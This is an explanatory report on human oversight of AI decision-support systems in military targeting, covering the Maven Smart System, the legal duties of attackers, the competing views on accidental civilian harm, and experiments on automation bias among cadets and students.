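# Human oversight of military AI and the risk of miscalculation and accidental harm to civilians and infrastructure

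## How militaries use AI in targeting, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of military AI means that people check what an AI system produces, approve or refuse what it proposes, and stop it when it goes wrong. Armed forces use AI for logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and intelligence analysis as well as in weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law protecting people in war. Oversight matters most in targeting, which is choosing what to attack and how, because a mistake there can kill civilians.

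In the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used a software platform called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was about ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. He may be right, but a person can make every final decision and still rely on information that software has assembled, with too little time or other information to notice errors in it.

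### From a commander's aims to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual, describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. NATO uses a similar cycle. In the first phase, the joint force commander states the objectives, ranks the priorities and sets the criteria for identifying a target.

In the second phase, target development, intelligence analysts and targeteers (specialists in preparing targets) study a system such as the enemy's air defences and pick out the parts whose loss would hurt it most. They keep an electronic folder on each candidate, whether a place or a person, with the intelligence on it and the legal and operational notes. The commander may then ask intelligence agencies to vet a candidate by checking that the folder describes its function correctly. In the next step, target validation, a board or similar body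 confirms that an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may use its weapons). Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

Much of the AI used in targeting helps identify possible targets. Software detects objects in imagery, combines the detections with other intelligence and suggests candidates. People involved in a Pentagon review told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, Maven completed in several minutes much of the target list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*).

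In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an application the US Air Force uses, with an optional AI feature that scans data sources for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk. If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's limits, the defence secretary or the president decides.

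In the fourth phase, the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and planners assign aircraft, missiles and other forces to the targets. Military lawyers advise throughout, and British forces also use a policy adviser. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the lawyer advises on whether the force could lawfully strike and the policy adviser on whether it should. In the fifth phase, the units plan their missions, check that the target is still at the location recorded in its folder and still worth attacking, and strike. Analysts then assess the results, including any damage to civilians.

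This process suits targets that a force knows about in advance. For targets that appear during the fighting, the force uses a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in these cases but concede that the intelligence may be less detailed. Soldiers and journalists often call the path from detection to strike the "kill chain".

On paper, many people review each target. But vetting, the most direct check of whether a building has been correctly identified, is optional. The manual reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or possibly dual-use (serving both civilians and armed forces), because vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies. An incorrect record that arouses no suspicion can therefore go on to validation without being vetted. The no-strike list has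 a similar gap, since it covers only places that someone has entered. Another Pentagon manual, which Aftergood (2016) described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, warns in bold type that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform that CSIS estimates had roughly 80,000 users in 2026.

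Maven's most basic job is to bring information together. The Los Angeles Times reported that it combines more than 150 data inputs, and CSIS puts the number at 179 in 2024 for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts gathered these from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

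Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then search the feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst reviews the label. If a user selects the detection as a target, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

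By 2026 Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Claude let a much wider range of people use Maven by typing questions in ordinary language. A former technology chief for Maven at the US agency for satellite intelligence said that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. These tasks are less clearly defined than drawing a box around a vehicle, and the results are harder to check at a glance. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out that year over limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies for its classified networks.

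*AI in Iran* (2026), a report from the defence market-research firm Forecast International, argues that Maven as a whole matters more than Claude, the language model inside it, and that even Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". It would be a mistake to picture Claude choosing the targets in Iran. This matters for oversight because an error can start in an old database entry, in a vision model, in a language model's summary or with an analyst, and all four look much the same on a commander's screen.

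CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people. CSIS does not give the rate of wrong targets for either cell.

### Advice to a person, or a decision made in advance

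Maven is mainly an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, such as targets or courses of action, for a person to accept or reject. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), by the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode, distinguishes three uses of such systems, which are describing a situation, predicting what will happen next, and prescribing what to do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give examples from other armed forces in *What is Human in Judgment?* These include Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to generate target recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine's Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data.

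An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. People decide beforehand what kind of object it may attack (its "target profile"), where, and for how long. Automated air defences work this way within narrow limits. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to hit, come close to this. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. A fire-and-forget missile is different because a person has already picked its specific target.

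The difference changes what a human check can do. The user of an autonomous weapon has to foresee errors before activating it, without knowing which object the sensors will match. ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* therefore asks states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. With decision support, someone can look at the actual building before an attack, which should be safer, but the software has already influenced which buildings that person sees, in what order and with what evidence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares the two technologies and treats unintended harm as a risk of both.

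### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a decision "loop". A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop supervises, and can stop, a system that can act by itself. Bode notes that the time available for a veto may be short, and that operators of some air defence systems have seconds to approve or veto an engagement. A human off the loop takes no part in finding, tracking or attacking the target.

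These labels describe only a person's position in the process. Someone in the loop may have an hour, the original images and the authority to refuse, or may have a few seconds and a coloured box on a screen. Bode argues that a human placed at the end of the process can give the appearance of control without affecting the outcome. The ICRC similarly worries that a commander using decision-support software might launch an attack solely on the basis of its output, acting as a "rubber stamp". Focusing on the final approval also draws attention away from earlier human choices, such as which data the system receives and who keeps those data current.

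### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so heavy reliance on a system that is nearly always right need not be bias. Kahn and colleagues, following earlier research, divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst might approve software's label of "missile launcher" although the image shows a water tanker. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer might see no warning on a target file and assume that the file is up to date. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials who examined the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, described this kind of expectation among some Maven users.

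Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is right. An officer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a clinic, because the last three warnings were false, can do as much damage as one who believes a false detection. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how often the system is right in the situation at hand. Kahn and colleagues point out that a person cannot both over-trust a system and be averse to it, but can avoid both errors. Calibrated trust is therefore possible in principle. Simply telling officers to be more sceptical does not produce it, since they may only replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

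A miscalculation is a decision to use or threaten force based on a false picture of the facts or of an opponent's intentions. Misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian person, vehicle, aircraft or building for a military one, can lead to miscalculation. For example, a crew might shoot down an airliner it has misidentified as an attacking jet, and a government might then miscalculate by taking this as the start of an offensive and retaliating. The ICRC warns that faster military operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

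### Three legal duties, and what counts as an accident

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on attackers that are relevant to targeting errors. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. An object counts as military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Old data can therefore be misleading, because an object's status can change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school or shop that becomes a lawful target when enemy troops occupy it and may stop being one when they leave.

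Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The third duty, as the ICRC's casebook on the law puts it, is to take all feasible precautions, which include verifying that the target is a military one. These duties fall on people, so an officer may use a program to inform the legal judgement but cannot hand the judgement over to it. In practice, the judgement depends heavily on other people's work. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, observes that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always comes from intelligence analysis.

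Civilians can die in an attack because the attacker meant to kill them, which the law prohibits. They can also die because the attacker struck a real military target, expecting and accepting some civilian deaths. The law permits this incidental harm, often called collateral damage, if it is not excessive and the attacker has taken feasible precautions. In an accident, the attacker believes something false, for instance that a school is a barracks or that a house is empty, and harms people whom nobody decided to harm or knowingly put at risk. An estimate of collateral damage offers weak protection against mistaking a school for a barracks, because it normally starts from the target file's description, and people inside a building listed as a barracks count as soldiers.

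An accidental strike on civilians can still be unlawful, because an attacker who skips a feasible check can breach the duty of precaution. Gary Corn, a law professor and former military lawyer who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of such a strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system that helped produce it.

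## Four views of where the danger lies

Everyone in this debate accepts that armed forces sometimes strike the wrong people or buildings, but they disagree about why, and about whether AI makes it more or less likely. The Pentagon and some researchers hold that strikes are more accurate when AI advises human decision-makers. Critics reply that a person can approve a strike without any real control over it. Others blame the institutions that design the targeting process, buy the software and set the incentives. Campaigners and the ICRC want to ban some uses however good the oversight is, above all autonomous weapons that target people. Some people hold more than one of these views.

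### AI advice can make strikes more accurate

People make lethal targeting mistakes without AI. In October 2015, a US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone hit a car driven by an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber, killing 10 civilians, seven of them children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. It is fairer to compare an AI system with this human record than with a reviewer who never makes mistakes.

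Much of the evidence on how such mistakes happen comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military and has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from several wars. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in about half of the cases where US forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, the troops had aimed at them, believing them to be combatants. US forces had assumed that the civilians died because they were close to a real target. A more precise bomb would not prevent deaths caused by mistaking civilians for combatants. The figure may not apply to a campaign against fixed military sites, because it covers only Afghanistan, where the enemy wore no uniform.

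An earlier report on human control of weapons, CNA (2018), describes a typical case. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw a group digging on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. One member of the group seemed to have a weapon slung on their back, and none wore the headscarf that women there usually wear. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

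Lewis and Ilachinski propose software for specific errors like these:

- Drone operators tend to zoom in just before a strike and miss people walking into the area. Object detection could keep watching the wider scene and raise an alert.
- An estimate of civilian harm may be days or weeks old by the time of the attack. Software could compare the images behind the estimate with new ones and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building.
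- Surveillance crews sometimes lose a target and pick up a civilian vehicle instead. Software could warn that the vehicle is no longer the same one.
- Crews using infrared sights can miss a red cross or red crescent. Software could look for these symbols, and Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

Lewis and Ilachinski then ask whether such tools could have prevented the Kabul strike. An alert about civilians near the car might have allowed time for a second look. The car had also reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. Analysts had a procedure for noting visits to suspicious places but not visits that suggested innocence, which software could have noted. This is a reconstruction, since they did not run any software on the footage.

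In the best-known staffing comparison for Maven, about 20 people matched a 2003 cell that drew on more than 2,000. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did this. She notes that many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history. She describes the manual process as inefficient and open to error at each step, from collecting data to matching weapons with targets. She also found that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve it. Her figures, like those from CSIS, measure efficiency and not civilian harm.

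The Pentagon's position in 2026 is that this efficiency leaves more room for human judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds, DefenseScoop reported. His spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to *War Games*, a Bloomberg report republished by Jewish World Review. Cooper also told his commanders in a May memo that protecting civilian life was a key part of their job, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

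The Pentagon's argument and CNA's concern different kinds of software, and evidence about one kind does not establish much about the other. Lewis and Ilachinski want tools built to protect civilians, but they see no sign of armed forces seeking such tools.

CNA suggested testing whether autonomy helps by comparing how often forces hit the wrong people with and without it. CNA was discussing autonomous weapons, but the same comparison would work for decision support. If strikes prepared with Maven went wrong more often than similar strikes prepared by hand, the claim of greater accuracy would be false.

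### Approval is not control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. It opened with a story from 2004, which Military Times retold. Nick Ellison, an army squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the man's face, had a moment to think and had the authority to stop his squad, but someone reviewing AI recommendations may have none of these advantages.

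Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". One person may have to supervise several AI systems at once, and in Ukraine AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the speed of these decisions makes it hard to establish whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike. The reviewer is still formally responsible, but their approval is weak evidence that they reviewed the recommendation.

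Bode and Watts (2021) make the most developed version of the argument in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and studied in detail four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that control can become meaningless because the system is too fast and the task too complex for the operator to deliberate. Control can also erode over the years as designers automate more functions and operators go from controlling the system to watching it. Armed forces then come to regard the reduced role as normal. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have little left to do, but what remains is impossibly complex, so their employers have unintentionally set them up to fail.

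Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control, in addition to the ability to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation in which it is being used, and must be able to scrutinise its decisions rather than simply trust them. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but warn that it will not solve the problem.

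Two things limit how widely their findings apply. They chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often operators prevented a disaster. And air defence crews may have only seconds to decide, whereas someone reviewing a building on a target list may have hours.

More time would not always help, though. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, operators often cannot see how an AI system reached its recommendation, and generative AI sometimes presents invented information as genuine. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input to a statistical system can greatly change its output. A reviewer who has learned how people make mistakes may therefore look for the wrong signs.

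Some who hold this view would put human judgement much earlier in the process. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that waiting until an AI system asks someone to approve or veto a particular strike is far too late. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. If commanders relax earlier checks because they expect the final reviewer to catch mistakes, adding that reviewer could make an error more likely to get through.

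Mysyshyn wants tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. Such tests could count against her view by showing that approval does amount to control. They would show this if ordinary reviewers, using the real interface at wartime speed, rejected most of the wrong recommendations that testers had planted and accepted most of the right ones.

### Institutions cause the accidents

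Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the real problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, and that asking whether AI took part in a bad strike misses the point. She also expects AI to magnify old errors, create new ones and spread both faster. But she argues that careful design can reduce most of these problems if the institution is committed to using AI only where it is suitable.

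A strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 shows how a process can fail even when someone in it has the right information. According to CNA, a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and were eventually about 12 kilometres from the US troops they were supposedly about to attack. Trained analysts watching the video reported children, but they could speak only to the drone's crew, who gave the troops more threatening descriptions and left the children out. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles. Better image recognition might have confirmed what the analysts saw without getting their report to the people making the decision.

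Drones in Afghanistan had a surprisingly high rate of incidents harming civilians, 10 times that of manned aircraft, even though they carried high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor sharing of information and the drones' reputation for precision, which made forces complacent and left their procedures inadequate. The comparison covers only one period of one war, but it counts against the expectation that more capable machines will reduce accidents by themselves.

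Better procedures can save lives. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned more carefully for the presence of civilians, observed normal life in an area before attacking, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer air strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. In the available data, the changes did not appear to make the missions less effective. CNA had helped to design the changes it assessed, so independent confirmation would be welcome. But when commanders stopped warning shots after a few had hurt civilians, total harm rose because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

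The other half of the argument is about incentives. Crootof observes that military contractors have reason to play up what their products can do, and that the law shields them from liability for defects, so the harm from those defects falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. She finds it telling that Anthropic, against its commercial interest, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but she does not think companies should have to guard against misuse. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also traces accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

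Crootof's last concern is that armed forces face too few consequences for accidents. She thinks criminal law is right to require intent, but as a result, victims of an honest mistake usually have no legal route to compensation and the armed force has little reason to learn from it. She proposes ways to compensate them. She also condemns the Pentagon under Hegseth for dismantling much of its civilian-protection work. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the related point at the hearing that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within a limit that people have set.

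This view is hard to test because it can explain almost any accident. An institution chose the software, the data and the operators, so whatever goes wrong is in some sense the institution's fault. A narrower, testable claim is that good procedures and incentives keep accidents rare whether or not a force uses AI. That claim would be wrong if a force with current data, time for checks and a strong record of protecting civilians adopted AI, changed nothing else, and then hit the wrong targets noticeably more often.

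### Some uses should be barred whatever the oversight

Anna Hehir works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), she argues that algorithms recognise patterns but do not understand context. She says that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child, or recognise surrender or the value of hesitation. For this reason, she reports, the ICRC and many civil society groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC separately calls for a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, but the ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that performed consistently.

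The distinction between people and objects has a practical basis. A missile or tank looks like a military object and usually remains one, but a fighter can lay down a weapon or be wounded, and the law protects that person from then on. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance and is not there to see the change. Even CNA, which is much more open to autonomy, recommends starting in settings such as underwater or air defence, where civilians are rare or easier to recognise, and considers fighters without uniforms in a city one of the hardest cases.

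Such weapons already exist. According to the headline of an August 2026 New York Times article by Andrew Kramer, a drone guided entirely by AI killed three Ukrainians. The article is included in the record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing.

Hehir thinks the case for a ban does not weaken as the technology improves. A weapon good enough to tell friend from foe could also hunt down chosen individuals or members of a particular group. If such weapons became cheap and widespread, governments and terrorists could use them for assassination or genocide, and reliable weapons would be more useful for this than unreliable ones. Oversight by the armed force that first develops such a weapon would not constrain later owners who want no oversight.

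She also makes an argument about scale, which applies to decision support as well. The law applies to each strike separately, and a strike expected to kill ten civilians may be lawful. If AI allows a force to carry out 1,000 such strikes in a day, thousands of civilians could die without any single attack being unlawful. Her example is hypothetical, and it counts equally against any technology that lets armed forces strike more often. But it shows that carefully reviewing every target would not necessarily limit the total number of deaths.

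A weapons expert due to address an Irish parliamentary committee planned to argue that it would be difficult to hold operators or companies responsible for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand, according to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) makes the widest demand. It calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, which appears to include decision-support systems such as Maven as well as weapons.

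Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises some of the same worries but does not treat them as decisive. It says that developers train these systems instead of programming them, and that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training. It also raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from narrow air defence roles to cities and ground combat. But it finds a serious case for military autonomy, since AI can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

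Field trials could disprove part of Hehir's case. Her statement that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish a combatant from a child is a factual claim, and she cites no test results for it. A weapon that reliably held fire when people surrendered or were wounded, in unfamiliar places and against opponents trying to fool it, would prove her wrong on that point. Answering her fear of misuse would require showing that states could keep such weapons out of the wrong hands, or that a ban would cause more civilian deaths than it prevented. The belief that a machine should never select a human being to kill is a moral claim, so accident statistics cannot disprove it.

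### Where the views part

Cooper and Mysyshyn could both be right about what happens at the moment of approval. Approval rates would not show whether reviewers catch errors. If reviewers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the software may be excellent, or nobody may be checking its output. Finding out which is true requires cases where the right answer is known, either from errors planted in an exercise or from investigations of real strikes.

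The comparison that CNA proposed may be impossible for real strikes because the necessary records may not exist. Feldstein asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon verifies target accuracy across thousands of strikes, and Klasing said that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. Hehir writes that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

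What could stop an error depends largely on where it begins. In Kabul, an alert about people near the car might have delayed the strike even if everyone was still wrong about the driver. But software that counted only suspicious stops, as the analysts did, would have led to the same false conclusion faster. In Mysyshyn's starker example, the people who set up a targeting system assume that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, and AI will not correct them. A final reviewer who shares that assumption probably won't either.

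Even those who expect AI to help disagree about speed. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend "tactical patience", using whatever time is available to verify a target before attacking, and suggest that AI could pause an attack when it detects a risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in January 2026 that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to the news site ExecutiveGov. A force can pursue both aims if it uses the time it saves to check targets, but not if it uses that time to attack more of them.

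The pace of decisions gives some reason to worry about the latter. War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This calculation is too simple, since many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war. Probasco reports a more demanding goal, for army units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Hehir mentions a reported aim of 1,000 strikes an hour, but Probasco's figure includes decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

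The views also differ on whether better design would be enough. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, as quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, calls for reinventing the department's procedures as if current AI had existed when they were first created. The War on the Rocks essay proposes redesigning oversight at the same time, with AI acting as a "red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The essay acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning could use up the time the machine saves, and that software may already have determined which options the commander sees. Bode and Watts would write their three conditions into international law as limits that no weapon may cross, rather than leave the matter to designers.

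The sharpest conflict is over what to do if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people. CNA suggests that using them might then count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires. Hehir and the ICRC would forbid using them to target people. A lower error rate would strengthen CNA's case but would not weaken much of Hehir's, because she also fears what a weapon that works well would make possible.

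## Do people catch a wrong recommendation? The experiments

Experiments can show whether people catch a machine's errors, because researchers control when the machine is wrong. The results so far are mixed. In one experiment, US officer cadets rarely followed bad advice from an AI. In another, a robot contradicted university students at random, and they changed their answers to match the robot's more than half the time.

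### Advice that people could check

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten trials, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

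After the cadet's first answer, a supposed team member usually gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep the answer or change it. The researchers described this adviser to cadets as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. They randomized whether the advice was right. With only two possible answers, the advice was no more useful than a coin toss, but the cadets had no way of knowing that.

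The comparison group came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. From these, Kahn and colleagues picked the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier trials with AI advice, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are shares of all such trials, including those where the advice was right and there was no error to catch. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on just the 870 trials where the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public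 18.2 per cent. The cadet estimate has a wide margin of error, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

The second pair of figures also understates how readily both groups gave up right answers, because some people who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake. Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many people who were right at first switched when the AI disagreed. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the trials were as accurate as in practice, about one in nine of the cadets who were right at first, and one in three of the public who were, switched to the wrong answer.

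| How often people followed wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Out of easier trials where the advice was wrong (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Out of those where the person had first been right (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate their aversion to algorithms. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so the figures would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The count more likely includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who were already right and agreed with the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an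 answer because they trusted themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI.

It is not clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training. But in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI and attitudes to it did not. The cause could be military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or greater effort. The public had also done the task in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

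The nine-country experiment gives some support, though uneven, to the idea that knowledge matters. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted all changes of answer, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Their result on accuracy is more useful, and it shows that among people with the least confidence in their own ability, accuracy rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

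### Advice that people could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They asked 135 students to imagine directing armed drones. In each of 12 trials, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with one symbol for enemies or another for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

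A life-sized robot, in the room or projected on a wall, then agreed or disagreed. It had told the students that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. The students answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the decision seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

Students' first identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 per cent. They also went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of their decisions on whether to kill.

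A second experiment, with 423 people online, produced larger effects. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This time the researchers also varied how human the robot seemed, but it made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications even when the disagreement came from a plain machine that responded in a text box. That makes the result more relevant to military software, which has no face or voice to influence people.

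The two sets of experiments differ most clearly in whether people could verify the answer. In the easier aircraft trials, the picture contained enough information to identify the plane. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so even careful participants had only their memory of something they had seen for less than a second.

Feedback probably mattered too. The practice rounds in the aircraft task gave people some idea of their own skill. Holbrook and colleagues gave a single practice trial, in which the robot agreed with the participant, and never told participants whether they or the robot had been right. A participant could therefore receive random advice 12 times without finding out that it was random.

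Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in harder trials. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. But the young people in the public sample got barely half their practice rounds right, little better than guessing, and they still changed their answers less often than the students in the robot experiment, who were right 72 per cent of the time. Confidence may matter more than skill. The students who reversed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed.

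These experiments don't separate the effect of military training from the effect of the task, because the cadets did the aircraft task and the students did the drone task. Holbrook and colleagues say their drone task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel.

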